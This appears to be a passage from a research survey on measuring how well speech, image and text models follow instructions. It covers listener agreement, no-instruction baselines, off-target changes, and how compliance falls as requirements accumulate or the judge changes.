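E-VOC has about eight ratings for each recording in the emotion-word task. If its listeners agreed this weakly, a judge with a correlation of 0.80 would be close to the highest correlation the ratings allow, so researchers couldn't use them to show much further improvement. Weak agreement is also a problem for training, because when listeners split almost evenly between two words, the majority label a model learns from depends largely on who happened to take part.

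*Knowing What to Stress* (Turetzky, Dekel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of sentence stress, scores speech systems with WhiStress, a program that detects stressed words. To validate WhiStress, the researchers had three listeners mark every stressed word in 50 synthesised recordings. The listeners' overall agreement with each other was a kappa of 0.36, and the detector's agreement with their majority vote was 0.32. The researchers accept the detector because pairs of listeners had similar kappas, from 0.29 to 0.40. However, this comparison favours the detector, because a majority vote is easier to match than one person's answers, as in MINT-Bench's validation, and because the low agreement between listeners makes a mediocre detector look acceptable.

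### What can a better listening test repair?

More raters help when the disagreement is random, but not when people really hear different things. If 45% of listeners hear the stress on "Sunday" and 40% hear it on "dog", polling a thousand of them will measure that split precisely but won't settle which word is stressed. In that case, the share of listeners who heard the requested word is a more useful result than a majority verdict.

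A forced choice avoids the problem of listeners using a rating scale differently, and it gives a known guessing rate. But someone who hears two stressed words can report only one. This partly explains why GPT-4o-mini-TTS did better in Turetzky and colleagues' test, where the detector could mark several words and needed only to include the right one. When told exactly which word to stress, the model succeeded 51.8% of the time. The score fell to 43.8% when a competing word also had to remain unstressed.

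To pass the strictest test, a system had to stress the right word in two different readings of the same sentence. In "She published the essay in the winter issue", a speaker should stress "winter" to correct someone who thought it ran in the spring, and "published" to correct someone who thought she had only sent a draft. GPT-4o-mini-TTS got both readings right for 11.5% of the sentences.

Paired comparisons suit graded control because people can often tell which of two recordings is angrier without agreeing on how angry either one is. In *Emo-LiPO*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini-TTS to produce four emotions at three intensities. Annotators compared the recordings in pairs and confirmed the intended order for 91% of the samples they checked. This supports the E-VOC finding, but the intensities were deliberately far apart, and the annotators may have been more likely to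 hear the intended order because they were verifying it.

However, comparing a pair of recordings shows only which one is stronger. If the "slightly angry" recording sounds furious and the "extremely angry" one sounds even angrier, the order is right, but the first recording still doesn't follow its instruction.

Overall quality can also influence which recording listeners choose. In *EmphTTS*, Li, Rech and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people which of two recordings had better emphasis. Their system and Qwen3-TTS were almost tied, with 45.7% and 44.8% of the choices, although an automatic detector had scored their system much higher (0.75 against 0.63). The researchers suggest that overall quality swayed listeners, and Qwen3-TTS sounded much more natural in a separate test. The detector may also have overrated their system, which they had trained with a reward from another detector, WhiStress.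 The same research group developed both detectors, so they may share some errors.

Careful design removes some of these influences. In the listening test for *dots.tts.edit* (2026), a speech-editing system, each trial contained only one type of edit, so listeners didn't have to weigh a change in pitch against a missing pause. They also heard every pair in both orders, which balances out any preference for the first or second recording.

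### Have newer systems narrowed the gap?

Listeners can clearly hear broad emotions in current synthetic speech. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) used emotion tags to make ElevenLabs voices sound tearful, frightened or sarcastic. Five listeners recognised the intended delivery in all 15 judgements of these recordings, but reported it in only 4 of 15 judgements of neutral readings of the same words. The test covered just three pairs of recordings, but the difference is large.

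Stress has improved too, though less than the ratings first suggest. In *EmpDPO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 364 native speakers of six languages to rate how strongly a highlighted word was emphasised, from 1 to 5, and to say whether any other word sounded emphasised.

| System | Emphasis on the target word | Another word sounded emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no emphasis requested | 2.73 | 42% |
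| Fish Audio S2 | 3.25 | 29% |
| WordVoice (English and Chinese only) | 3.37 | 36% |
| EmpDPO | 3.56 | 32% |

The target word scored 2.73 even when nobody had asked the system to stress it. In many sentences that word naturally carries a little stress, and highlighting it on the screen may also lead listeners to hear stress there. The best system scored 3.56, so it improved on its own base model by 0.83 points, which is a real gain but much smaller than the raw score suggests. These ratings can't be compared directly with E-VOC's 26.5%, because E-VOC's listeners had to find the word themselves.

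Most of this progress depends on special markers around the word, not on ordinary language. When the same researchers asked Qwen3-TTS in plain language to emphasise a word, a detector's score for that word rose by only 0.017, compared with 0.129 for Fish Audio's emphasis tag. They didn't test this with listeners, but *Diagnose, Then Refine* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference when ten paid listeners rated how well systems carried out a request for stress, from 1 to 5. CosyVoice2 scored 2.15 with a written instruction, which it often read aloud, and 4.32 in a version that used markers. The paper's own specialised model scored 4.57. A user who knows the right markup can now place stress fairly well, but the gap E-VOC measured for plain-language requests may not have narrowed much.

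Models look better when listeners rate how well they follow a whole instruction. In Yang and colleagues' study, listeners gave Ming-Omni-TTS 3.75 out of 5 and Qwen3-TTS 4.06 for following Chinese voice descriptions. Someone judging a whole description can forgive a weak detail, whereas E-VOC's tests of age and stress each depended on a single attribute.

Some nonverbal sounds also remain difficult. *NVV-SuperBench* (Xue, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems on 45 kinds of nonverbal sound, using both listeners and automatic measures. The systems were persistently weak at quiet mouth sounds, such as lip smacks, and long emotional sounds, such as crying. How well a system controlled these sounds often had little to do with its general speech quality.

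The evidence on age is weaker because it comes from a classifier, which the E-VOC researchers had distrusted as a substitute for listeners. *Beyond Controllability* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, tested seven open systems on requests for four age groups. Every system did worst on either children or the elderly, and four produced a recognisably elderly voice less often than the 25% expected by chance. Qwen3-TTS, however, was most accurate on children.

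That may be real progress, but the classifier counted any voice that sounded under 20 as a child, while E-VOC's children were 4 to 12. Under the wider definition, GPT-4o-mini-TTS's success rate for child voices in E-VOC would have been 32% instead of 4%.

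## Did the instruction cause the result, and did anything else change?

An output can match an instruction that had no effect on it. In E-VOC, for example, GPT-4o-mini-TTS usually sounded adult whether or not the instruction asked for an adult. An instruction can also cause unwanted changes along with the intended one, as when a request for a deeper voice also makes it slower. Researchers can't detect either problem by comparing one output with its instruction. They also need an output made without the instruction.

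### The no-instruction baseline

The *no-instruction baseline* is the score a model earns when it gets the request without the requirements. Researchers score this output against the requirements anyway and subtract:

Effect of the instruction = score with the instruction − score without it

*OV-InstructTTS* (Ren, Yi and colleagues, 2026) measured such a baseline for audiobook speech. A language model read the passage around each line of the novel and wrote the kind of direction a director might give a voice actor. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored how well each recording fitted its direction, on a scale from 0 to 100, and eight Mandarin speakers rated the fit from 1 to 5.

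| Speech | Gemini's score | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original audiobook recording | 76.02 | 4.33 |
| Best system, which reasons about the direction before speaking | 71.57 | 3.91 |
| Simpler system, with the direction | 67.70 | 3.74 |
| Simpler system, without any direction | 66.34 | 3.61 |

The best system scored 71.57, which is 5.23 points above the 66.34 for speech made without a direction. The original recording scored only 9.68 points above that baseline, so the best system closed just over half the gap. For the simpler system, the direction added only 1.36 points. Listeners' ratings show a similar pattern, but each has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

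The wording of the lines probably explains much of the high baseline. One line is "Why did you choose such a servant?", and its direction calls for doubt and contempt. Most people would read it that way without the direction. Another possible reason is that Gemini rarely gives low scores.

Without a baseline, a comparison between systems is easy to misread. CosyVoice2 scored 66.99 without receiving a direction, while Higgs Audio V2 received one and scored 65.10. Listeners also rated CosyVoice2 higher than GPT-4o for following the directions (2.94 versus 2.42), although only GPT-4o had received them. CosyVoice2 sounded more natural, which may have influenced the ratings. Ren and colleagues had converted GPT-4o's voice to match the target speaker, which may have made its speech sound worse.

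Text models also meet many requirements without being told to. In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), models reliably met 41.1% of the requirements that researchers had left out of the prompt, such as starting with a summary. Leaving a requirement out still lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. Sharma and colleagues replaced requirements in their benchmark that models would meet without being told to.

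A requirement that a model meets by default can still be worth stating. *What Prompts Don't Say* reports that prompts regressed almost twice as much on unstated requirements as on stated ones after model updates.

### Requests that contradict the default

If a system's voice is already deep by default, asking for a deep voice can change little, so a small effect doesn't prove that the system ignores instructions. A request that contradicts the default is a better test.

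In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on image models with 1,831 scenes based on recorded stereotypes. Each scene has a neutral prompt, one that names the stereotypical attribute and one that names the opposite. For example, Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation". When the prompt asked for a woman mover, it still drew a man in every sampled image.

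Each prompt produced three images. In scenes where all three images from the neutral prompt showed the stereotype, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time. Requests for the opposite succeeded 54% of the time and produced the stereotype 31% of the time.

The model almost always succeeded when asked for the stereotype, but only about half the time when asked for the opposite. Asking for the opposite still had the larger effect, raising that attribute from 0% to 54%. Asking for the stereotype changed almost nothing, because the neutral images in these scenes already showed it. The neutral baselines are somewhat too extreme, because the researchers used the same images to group the scenes, but the gap between the two success rates was about as large on new images. The researchers also kept only scenes in which Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype, so the results don't describe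 ordinary prompts.

### Comparing matched recordings

An *off-target change* is a change in an attribute that the instruction did not ask to change. To find one, researchers make two outputs under the same conditions, one with the instruction (*y*₁) and one without it (*y*₀). For any measurement *z*, such as pitch, the *paired difference* is:

Δ*z* = *z*(*y*₁) − *z*(*y*₀)

In *Beyond Prompt Adherence* (August 2026), Zhou and Wu used paired differences to audit three speech systems that imitate a reference speaker. Each system imitated six speakers reading ten texts, with three random seeds (numbers that fix a model's random choices). For every combination of speaker, text and seed, it made one neutral recording, six with a descriptor such as "deep", and four controls, for a total of 5,940 recordings across the three systems.

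The main analysis covers three descriptors. For each one, the researchers chose two of eight measurements as targets and treated the other six as off-target.

| Descriptor | What should change |
|---|---|
| Deep | Lower pitch; lower roll-off, the frequency below which 85% of the sound's energy lies |
| Bright | Higher roll-off; higher spectral centroid, the average frequency weighted by energy |
| Rough | Higher spectral flatness, or more noise-like sound; more frequent crossings of zero by the sound wave |

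The remaining measurements are speaking rate, duration and loudness. To compare all the measurements, Zhou and Wu divided each difference by a fixed scale, such as 3 semitones for pitch, 0.8 words per second for speaking rate and 1 second for duration. They called an off-target change substantial if it reached half its scale.

Suppose a neutral recording of 12 words lasts 4 seconds, and the "deep" version is 3 semitones lower and lasts 4.8 seconds. The pitch moves by one full scale in the right direction. The speaking rate falls from 3 to 2.5 words per second, which is 0.63 of its scale, and the duration grows by 0.8 of its scale. Both off-target changes are substantial, but they reflect the same slowdown.

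The researchers also compared neutral recordings made with different seeds. They counted a response to a descriptor as clear only if the target measurements changed by more than this random variation would explain.

| System | Descriptor | Moved in the right direction | Clear responses, out of 180 | Clear responses with a substantial off-target change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice3 | Deep | 84.4% | 32 | 93.8% |
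| | Bright | 71.1% | 99 | 89.9% |
| | Rough | 44.4% | 57 | 87.7% |
| VoxCPM2 | Deep | 77.2% | 24 | 95.8% |
| | Bright | 47.8% | 55 | 87.3% |
| | Rough | 53.9% | 51 | 94.1% |
| Fish-Speech-S2 | Deep | 71.1% | 2 | 100% |
| | Bright | 48.9% | 55 | 54.5% |
| | Rough | 49.4% | 53 | 81.1% |

Chance alone would move about half the recordings in the right direction, so the systems responded consistently to "deep", and CosyVoice3 also responded consistently to "bright". But most of the "deep" responses were small. In Fish-Speech-S2, 71.1% of the recordings moved in the right direction, but only 2 of 180 moved further than a change of seed could explain. A user who asked once for a deeper voice would often get a change no larger than a different seed could produce.

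When a response was clear, something else usually changed too. Across the eight rows with at least ten clear responses, the share of those responses with a substantial off-target change ranged from 54.5% to 95.8%. The words stayed correct in at least 99.4% of recordings, and the voices remained similar to the reference speakers, so broken recordings don't explain the result.

### How much of the change comes from the descriptor?

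The controls show that adding any instruction can alter a voice. A neutral instruction about reading caused systematic shifts in seven of the eight measurements in VoxCPM2, five in CosyVoice3 and none in Fish-Speech-S2. A nonsense descriptor did so in five, five and two, respectively. Some of the off-target change with "deep" may therefore come from adding an instruction at all. Comparing "deep" with the neutral instruction, instead of with no instruction, would help isolate the effect of the word.

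Asking directly for a lower pitch lowered it in all three systems, but by an average of only 4.8 to 7.3 Hz. For a voice at 120 Hz, a drop of 7.3 Hz is about one semitone.

Random variation could also inflate the off-target figures. Each recording has six chances to show an off-target change, and the cut-off of half a scale doesn't depend on how much a measurement varies between seeds. To judge the effect, we would need to know how often two neutral recordings differ by that much. The averages are better evidence because random changes tend to cancel out in them. Among the clear responses in those eight rows, two to five off-target measurements still shifted systematically.

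Listeners heard the requested change together with an off-target change less often than the measurements showed both. Ten people compared 45 descriptor recordings with their neutral versions, with three people judging each pair. The majority heard the requested change in 23 pairs, and also heard an off-target change in 10 of those (43%). They heard an off-target change in 13 of the other 22 pairs (59%). The sample is small and the listeners often disagreed, but the result suggests that many of the measured changes are too slight to matter to a user.

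### When is an accompanying change a fault?

Some of the target sets chosen for the audit separate features that are physically linked. For "deep", a lower roll-off counts as success, but a lower spectral centroid counts as off-target. Both fall when a sound loses high frequencies, so a system could hardly lower one without the other, and even a skilled actor would probably fail this test.

People may hear a voice as "rough" because it is irregular and creaky, even if it isn't especially noise-like. Zhou and Wu acknowledge that their two measurements are weak substitutes for perceived roughness. These measurements moved in the right direction about half the time, which could mean that the word had no effect on the systems' output or that the measurements failed to detect the effect.

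A change that the instruction doesn't mention can also be part of what a word means. Someone who asks for a "deep" voice may imagine a slow, heavy one and be pleased when the speech slows down. But the slowdown is a fault if the recording has to fit a fixed gap in a film. To find out what the word usually implies, researchers could ask actors for a deep voice and measure what else they change.

The differences between systems suggest that at least some of the additional changes are specific to each model. When asked for a deep voice, CosyVoice3 changed its speaking rate, while VoxCPM2 lowered its pitch and the main other change was a drop in loudness. If slow speech were part of what "deep" means, we would expect a more consistent pattern.

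For images, *ConserveEdit* (2026) allows only the additional changes that the edit would naturally cause. Replacing a lamp permits limited changes to its shadow and reflection, but not to a face or a distant object. This rule is harder to apply to voices because a descriptor affects the whole recording. A user can also specify in the instruction which other changes are allowed. For example, if the user asks for "a deeper voice at the same speed", a slowdown breaks a stated requirement.

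### Choosing among three attempts

Zhou and Wu also tried to reduce off-target change without retraining the systems. Their method, VoDER-Cal, generates three candidates and works in three steps:

1. Discard any candidate that has the wrong words, sounds like a different speaker or lacks a clear response.
2. Discard any whose response is less than 75% as strong as the strongest of the three.
3. Choose the remaining candidate with the smallest off-target change, or return nothing if none remains.

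The researchers judged the result partly by off-target measurements that the method had not used when choosing. A recording counts as a joint success if it has a clear response, the right words, the right speaker and little off-target change.

| Method | Joint success | Average off-target change, in scales |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 4.8% | 0.325 |
| Three attempts, choosing the strongest response | 14.1% | 0.344 |
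| Three attempts, choosing with VoDER-Cal | 14.3% | 0.276 |
| Best possible choice from the three | 14.6% | 0.225 |

Nearly all of the rise in joint success comes from having three attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds 4.8% of the time, at least one of three will succeed 13.7% of the time. Only 11.5% of single attempts passed the checks on response, words and speaker, so off-target change wasn't the main obstacle.

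VoDER-Cal reduces the average off-target change, and listeners could hear the difference. In 63.3% of judgements, they found its choice closer to the neutral recording in speed, loudness, pitch or voice quality, compared with 9.9% for the strongest response. But they also more often found that the strongest response expressed the descriptor better (29.6% against 20.7%), so some of the improvement comes from expressing the descriptor more weakly.

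### What should stay the same in an edited image?

Unwanted changes are easier to detect in image editing because the user supplies the original. *Beyond Plausibility* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced VeriEdit-Bench, which has 1,740 edits to charts, slides, web pages and vector graphics. The researchers changed the code behind each design, for example to recolour a bar, and rendered it before and after, so they know exactly which pixels should change. The editing model sees only the original image and the instruction.

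Four scores from 0 to 100 measure the result:

- *Fidelity* is how much closer the edited region came to the target.
- *Preservation* is how well everything outside that region still matches the original.
- *Localisation* is whether the changes cover the right region and stay inside it.
- *Magnitude* is whether the change has the right strength and direction.

Fidelity has a no-instruction baseline built in. If *b* is the agreement between the untouched image and the target in the edited region, and *q* is the agreement after editing, then:

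Fidelity = 100 × (*q* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

Suppose 20% of the region matches the target before the edit and 60% matches after it. Fidelity is 100 × 0.40 / 0.80 = 50. An edit that brings the region no closer to the target gets 0.

The overall score is based on the harmonic mean of each image's four scores, which is zero if any of the four is zero. With an ordinary average, a model could score 25 points by returning every image unchanged.

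| System | Fidelity | Preservation | Localisation | Magnitude | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched image | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 37.1 | 84.5 | 56.9 | 84.1 | 47.1 |
| FireRed-Edit (best open model) | 13.4 | 85.1 | 44.3 | 68.8 | 21.9 |
| FLUX.1-Kontext (open) | 3.8 | 91.6 | 28.2 | 46.7 | 8.8 |

FLUX.1-Kontext is best at preserving the original but rarely makes the requested change. Of the GPT-Image-2 outputs that largely achieved the requested colour, 12.5% still scored below 50 for preservation and 17.7% scored below 50 for localisation.

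The low fidelity scores partly reflect a strict standard. In one case, FLUX.2-dev was asked to turn parts of a web page a particular purple but used a more magenta shade. It scored 0 for fidelity, despite scoring 82.6 for localisation and 97.4 for magnitude. A designer matching a brand colour would reject that result, but many users wouldn't notice the difference.

This method needs a single correct result, which most edits to photographs don't have. *GRADE* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a judge model, and varies what must stay the same across 520 edits to academic images. When a model fills a gap in a timeline, the rest of the image must stay the same. When it draws the product of a chemical reaction, only the drawing style must stay the same. When it turns a picture of a machine part into technical drawings, nothing has to match the original. Here too, a model can score well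 on preservation while failing most of the edits. DreamOmni scored 83.2 for consistency, slightly above GPT-Image-1.5, but got only 1.0% of the edits fully right, largely because it changed little or nothing.

### Styles that nobody requested

A model that creates an image from scratch has no original to preserve, but it still adds things that the prompt doesn't mention. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave four open models the same prompts and trained a classifier to identify which model had made each image. On new prompts, the classifier was right 100% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People choosing between two models were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

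Much of the signal that identifies a model is in fine texture that few users would care about, but some of it is visible. Qwen-Image drew larger objects than the other models. A classifier that read only written descriptions of the images' backgrounds identified the model 71.8% of the time, though the prompts had not specified those backgrounds. A prompt that leaves the background open permits any background, so these additions aren't failures, but they show that much of a good-looking image's style may come from the model instead of the instruction.

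Stating the attribute reduces the influence of such defaults. In *DefaultShift*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that image models and the faster versions meant to replace them often defaulted to different colours for the same object. Naming the colour in the prompt reduced the difference by 74–90%. A baseline measured on the slower model without the instruction may therefore be wrong for its replacement.

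Training can create new defaults, meaning details a model adds without being asked. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) studies a method in which a critic model rewrites the prompt after a failed image, and the image model learns from the rewritten version. When a request for four brown monkeys produced only three, the critic restated the number but also added a mossy log and sunset light. In 59–74% of its rewrites, the critic added a setting or lighting that nobody had requested. In an experiment with a critic that always added a sunset, the share of images showing a sunset increased from 2.2% to over 80% within five rounds of training.

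Their remedy applies the paired difference to training. The critic's description appears in two versions that differ only in the mistake, such as "four" and "three" monkeys. The image model learns only from the difference between its predictions for the two versions. Both versions mention the sunset, so its effect largely cancels out, and the share of sunset images stayed below 4%.

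## How does success change with more requirements or different wording?

An ordinary benchmark score averages over instructions that differ in many ways, so a low score doesn't show what made the instructions hard. Some researchers instead change one thing at a time, usually the number of requirements or the wording, and keep the rest as constant as they can.

### From one requirement to twelve

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, August 2026) introduced Constraint Saturation Evaluation and used it to test 15 language models. A program builds each instruction from a topic and one to twelve requirements drawn from 36 types. One instruction asks for a short essay about renewable energy with four requirements: three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, no word longer than eight letters, no letter "e", and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

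The program picks each requirement's numbers from the same range regardless of the list's length, and it shuffles the requirements. It also rejects combinations that it can prove impossible, which removed about 32% of random sets of four requirements and 98% of sets of twelve. Long lists therefore contain only requirements that are compatible with many others, but Vasileva found no sign that these were easier or harder than the rest when given alone.

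Other programs made all 369,753 checks. About 15% of these were on deliberately impossible instructions, which the scores below leave out.

| Requirements at once | Requirement-level score | All-met score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| 8 | 40.7% | 5.7% |
| 12 | 29.2% | 1.4% |

The strongest model, GPT-5.5, fell below an all-met score of 50% at seven requirements, Claude Opus 4.7 at six, and 12 of the 15 models at three or fewer.

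These thresholds partly depend on how much a model is allowed to write. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked tenth with a limit of 4,096 tokens and second with 16,384, because its reasoning used up much of the lower limit. The other models kept the lower limit in the main test. When Vasileva later gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a higher limit, its threshold rose from three requirements to five.

### Is it a phase transition?

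Vasileva calls the collapse a "phase transition", a term from physics for an abrupt change at a threshold, such as water freezing. But the curve that she fits to the all-met score is smooth. With *k* requirements, it is:

All-met score ≈ e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.003

Each added requirement reduces the score to about 69% of its previous value. The largest drop, about 22 points, comes between one requirement and two, and there is no sudden drop after that. The thresholds above only show where each model's score falls below 50%, a cutoff that Vasileva chose.

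Independent failures would also produce a smooth decline. With *k* independent requirements, the all-met score is the requirement-level score raised to the power of *k*. The table applies this formula to GPT-5.5.

| Requirements | GPT-5.5's requirement-level score | All-met score if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 98% |
| 5 | 90.4% | 60% |
| 6 | 85.8% | 40% |
| 7 | 83.8% | 29% |

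This calculation predicts that GPT-5.5 would fall below half at six requirements, but it did so at seven. Claude Opus 4.7 was predicted to fall below half at four, but did so at six. Across all 15 models, the predicted average all-met score with eight requirements is about 1.5%, and the actual average was 5.7%. So the models did better than they would if failures were independent, whereas a sudden breakdown would have made them do worse.

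The likely reason is again that failures cluster. A refusal or an unfinished answer, for example, can fail many requirements at once. Vasileva describes the failures as nearly independent because their average correlation between pairs of requirements was only 0.067. But a list of eight requirements has 28 pairs, so even weak correlations can noticeably raise the all-met score.

Vasileva also compares models with a prediction that assumes they meet each requirement independently. She reports that models beat it by 26 points with one requirement and by about 1 point with twelve. The independence assumption has no effect when there is only one requirement, so the 26-point gap must come from how she calculates the prediction. She uses success rates averaged over all list lengths, which are too low for short lists.

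She concludes that the collapse comes from many small chances of failure adding up, without interference between requirements. But for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, the main cause was that each requirement became harder to meet as the list grew. Its success rate on each requirement fell from 98.4% when it was given one to 83.8% when it was given seven. If the rate had stayed at 98.4% and the requirements were independent, it would have met all seven 89% of the time, but it did so less than half the time. This drop can happen without a conflict between any particular pair of requirements.

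### Which requirements suffer most?

As the list of requirements grew, success fell fastest on those about structure and order. Each added requirement lowered their success rate by about 7.3% of what it was when they were given alone, compared with 3.6% for requirements about particular words and letters.

| Requirement | Success when given alone | Average over all list lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
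| Start each sentence with the last word of the one before | 86% | 30% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Include certain words | 98% | 80% |
| Avoid a certain word | 98% | 90% |

Vasileva suggests that models struggle with requirements they have to track throughout the answer. A model only has to include the word "solar" once, but it has to keep counting paragraphs until the end. This explanation fits most of the table, but not the requirement to avoid a letter. That requirement applies to every word, yet the models' success rate on it with eight or more requirements was still 95% of their rate when it was the only one.

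Requirements that depend on the same feature of the answer tend to fail together. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences will usually also fail a requirement that the sentences' first letters spell a word of a given length.

Some answers passed the program's check without giving the user anything, like the one-word answer "config". When the instruction asked for a set number of code blocks, 82.4% of the passing answers contained empty ones.

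Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. Telling a model to plan before writing had no consistent effect. Having it check and revise its answer or giving it five attempts each raised the threshold by at most one or two requirements. Five attempts raised success by at most 22 to 24 points. If the attempts had been independent, the gain would have been 51 to 54 points, so a model that fails an instruction once often fails it again.

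### How much can one model hold?

The 36 types differ in difficulty, so prompts with seven requirements are not all equally hard. In October 2026, Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* proposed a uniform unit of load. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules, each an instruction to replace one word with another. The rules are about equally simple and don't affect one another, and a program can determine the correct output at every position.

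Kutomanov tested GPT-4o mini, an older small model, with 2,958 requests, which produced 642,430 replacements to check. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of replacements right, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

These figures don't mean that GPT-4o mini is better than GPT-5.5, which fell below half at seven requirements. Replacing a word is much easier than writing an essay in which no word appears twice. Kutomanov also counts single replacements, while Vasileva counts answers without any failure. If a text needed 37 replacements and each had an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole text would be correct only 15% of the time.

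Kutomanov also describes earlier tests with long lists of requirements. In one, the best of 20 models included only 68% of 500 required words in a business report. In another, the measured success rate depended on the checker. A judge model passed 65.7% of answers as meeting all ten requirements, while programs passed 21.3%.

### Load per section and total load

A long document can have dozens of requirements even if each passage has to meet only a few. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tests this by attaching requirements to sections. In one task, the model writes about the Ice Hockey World Championships from a three-section outline. The history section has to be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and cover certain topics. The other two sections have their own requirements.

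This lets researchers separate the load per section from the total load:

| Document | Requirements per section | Total requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Four sections | 2 | 8 |
| Eight sections | 2 | 16 |
| Two sections | 8 | 16 |

Going from four sections to eight doubles the total number of requirements but leaves the number per section unchanged. The eight-section and two-section documents have the same total, but a writer has to satisfy four times as many requirements at once in the two-section document.

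Goldstein and colleagues compared sections that had the same number of requirements but appeared in documents with more or fewer requirements elsewhere. Their four levels of load range from "few" to "numerous". The table shows the average change in a section's score for each step up in load.

| Model | Change per step, in points |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open) | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.7 |
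| GPT-5.5 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.5 |

Over all three steps, GPT-5.5 would lose about 4.5 points and GPT-5 nano about 16.5. Requirements elsewhere in the document therefore have little effect on the strongest models but clearly affect the small one.

This is compatible with Vasileva's results because her requirements mostly apply to the whole answer, so each addition makes the same text harder to write. The scores also measure different things. The LIFT score is a weighted average over single requirements, which can stay constant while the all-met score falls. If a model meets each requirement 97% of the time, independently, its average is 97% for both the four-section and the eight-section document, but its chance of meeting every requirement is 78% for the four-section document and 61% for the eight-section one. A user who needs a document without errors should therefore consider the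 total number of requirements, even if the model handles each section well.

LIFT also includes tasks without an outline, in which every requirement applies to the whole document. These tasks contain far fewer requirements, but the strongest models did much worse on them. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on documents with outlines and 0.71 on those without. Among tasks with at most ten requirements in total, all but one of the compared models scored significantly lower without an outline.

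Whole-document requirements are probably harder because they all have to hold in the same text, whereas one section can be in German and another in capitals. The generation process doesn't check the full set of requirements for contradictions, so some of these tasks may be impossible.

On these tasks, GPT-5 nano scored 0.71, the same as GPT-5.5 and above Claude Fable 5 at 0.65, even though it was far behind both on documents with outlines. Because a small model matched a much stronger one, these tasks may be measuring something other than the ability to follow instructions. For example, a model that writes a longer document has more chances to break a rule.

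The scores near 1 are probably too high. Gemma 4 31B judges the requirements about content, lists, tables and code, and in a comparison with human labels, it accepted 45 of the 78 outputs that people had rejected. It accepted 68 of the 78 when it saw a whole document instead of one section, so its leniency can't explain why scores were lower on tasks without an outline.

### Requirements spread over a conversation

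Users often add requirements during a conversation. ComplexIF, which Xu and colleagues released in November 2026, tests 14 models on such conversations and scores only the final reply. One part has 1,245 tasks with one to three requirements that programs check, spread over four to ten user messages. The other has 1,471 tasks with a median of six requirements, and judge models check most of these requirements.

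| | Program-checked part | Judge-scored part |
|---|---|---|
| Average requirement-level score | 37.5% | 90.6% |
| Best model | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Best all-met score | 48.4% | 76.5% |

The program-checked requirements come from IFBench, so many of them are unusual. The judge-scored ones are closer to what users normally ask for, such as keeping to a persona. This explains much of the difference in scores and may also be why a different model scores highest on each part. But the two parts rank the 14 models similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92.

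On the program-checked part, the average all-met score fell from 33.4% with one requirement to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, while the requirement-level score stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%. Xu and colleagues conclude that adding requirements doesn't make each one harder to meet, but in Vasileva's test it clearly did.

The disagreement probably comes from Xu and colleagues' filter, which kept only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight tries. The filter was more likely to remove a task with three requirements if any of them was hard, so the longer lists that remained probably contain easier requirements, which would hide a decline in the requirement-level score. Vasileva removed only combinations that a program could prove impossible, so her comparison of list lengths is better evidence of whether the score declines.

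Models didn't seem to forget what users had said earlier. They met requirements from the opening message as often as those stated just before the final reply, and conversation length made no clear difference. This makes it less likely that multi-turn scores on AdvancedIF are lower because models lose track of earlier messages. Forgetting may still matter in longer conversations. Kutomanov reports that in *SEQUOR*, compliance with even a single requirement fell by more than 11% over 50 turns.

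Reasoning before answering raised the all-met score of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%, but the model wrote several times as much text. By contrast, Vasileva's instruction to plan first had no consistent effect, perhaps because a short plan gives a model less chance to check its work than long reasoning does.

### What changes when the judge changes?

In the judge-scored part, Xu and colleagues had three judge models score the same replies. The table shows all-met scores for four of the models tested.

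| Model tested | Judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Judged by GPT-5.5 | Judged by GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.8% | 68.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 55.3% | 48.0% | 55.5% |

A model's score shifted by 5 to 9 points depending on the judge. The overall ranking barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.97 between judges. Claude Opus 4.6 gave itself the highest score, but the other two judges also ranked it first.

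The wide range of average scores, from 53.0% to 76.5%, helps keep the ranking stable, but models with similar scores can still swap places when the judge changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro when Claude Opus was the judge and lost to it with the other two judges. A difference of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another if only one judge scored them.

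### Does a small change of wording matter?

How an instruction is presented also affects compliance. Kutomanov describes a test that varied the format and position of 10 to 160 rules. The best format differed between models, but the number of rules mattered more. By 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one, however the rules were presented.

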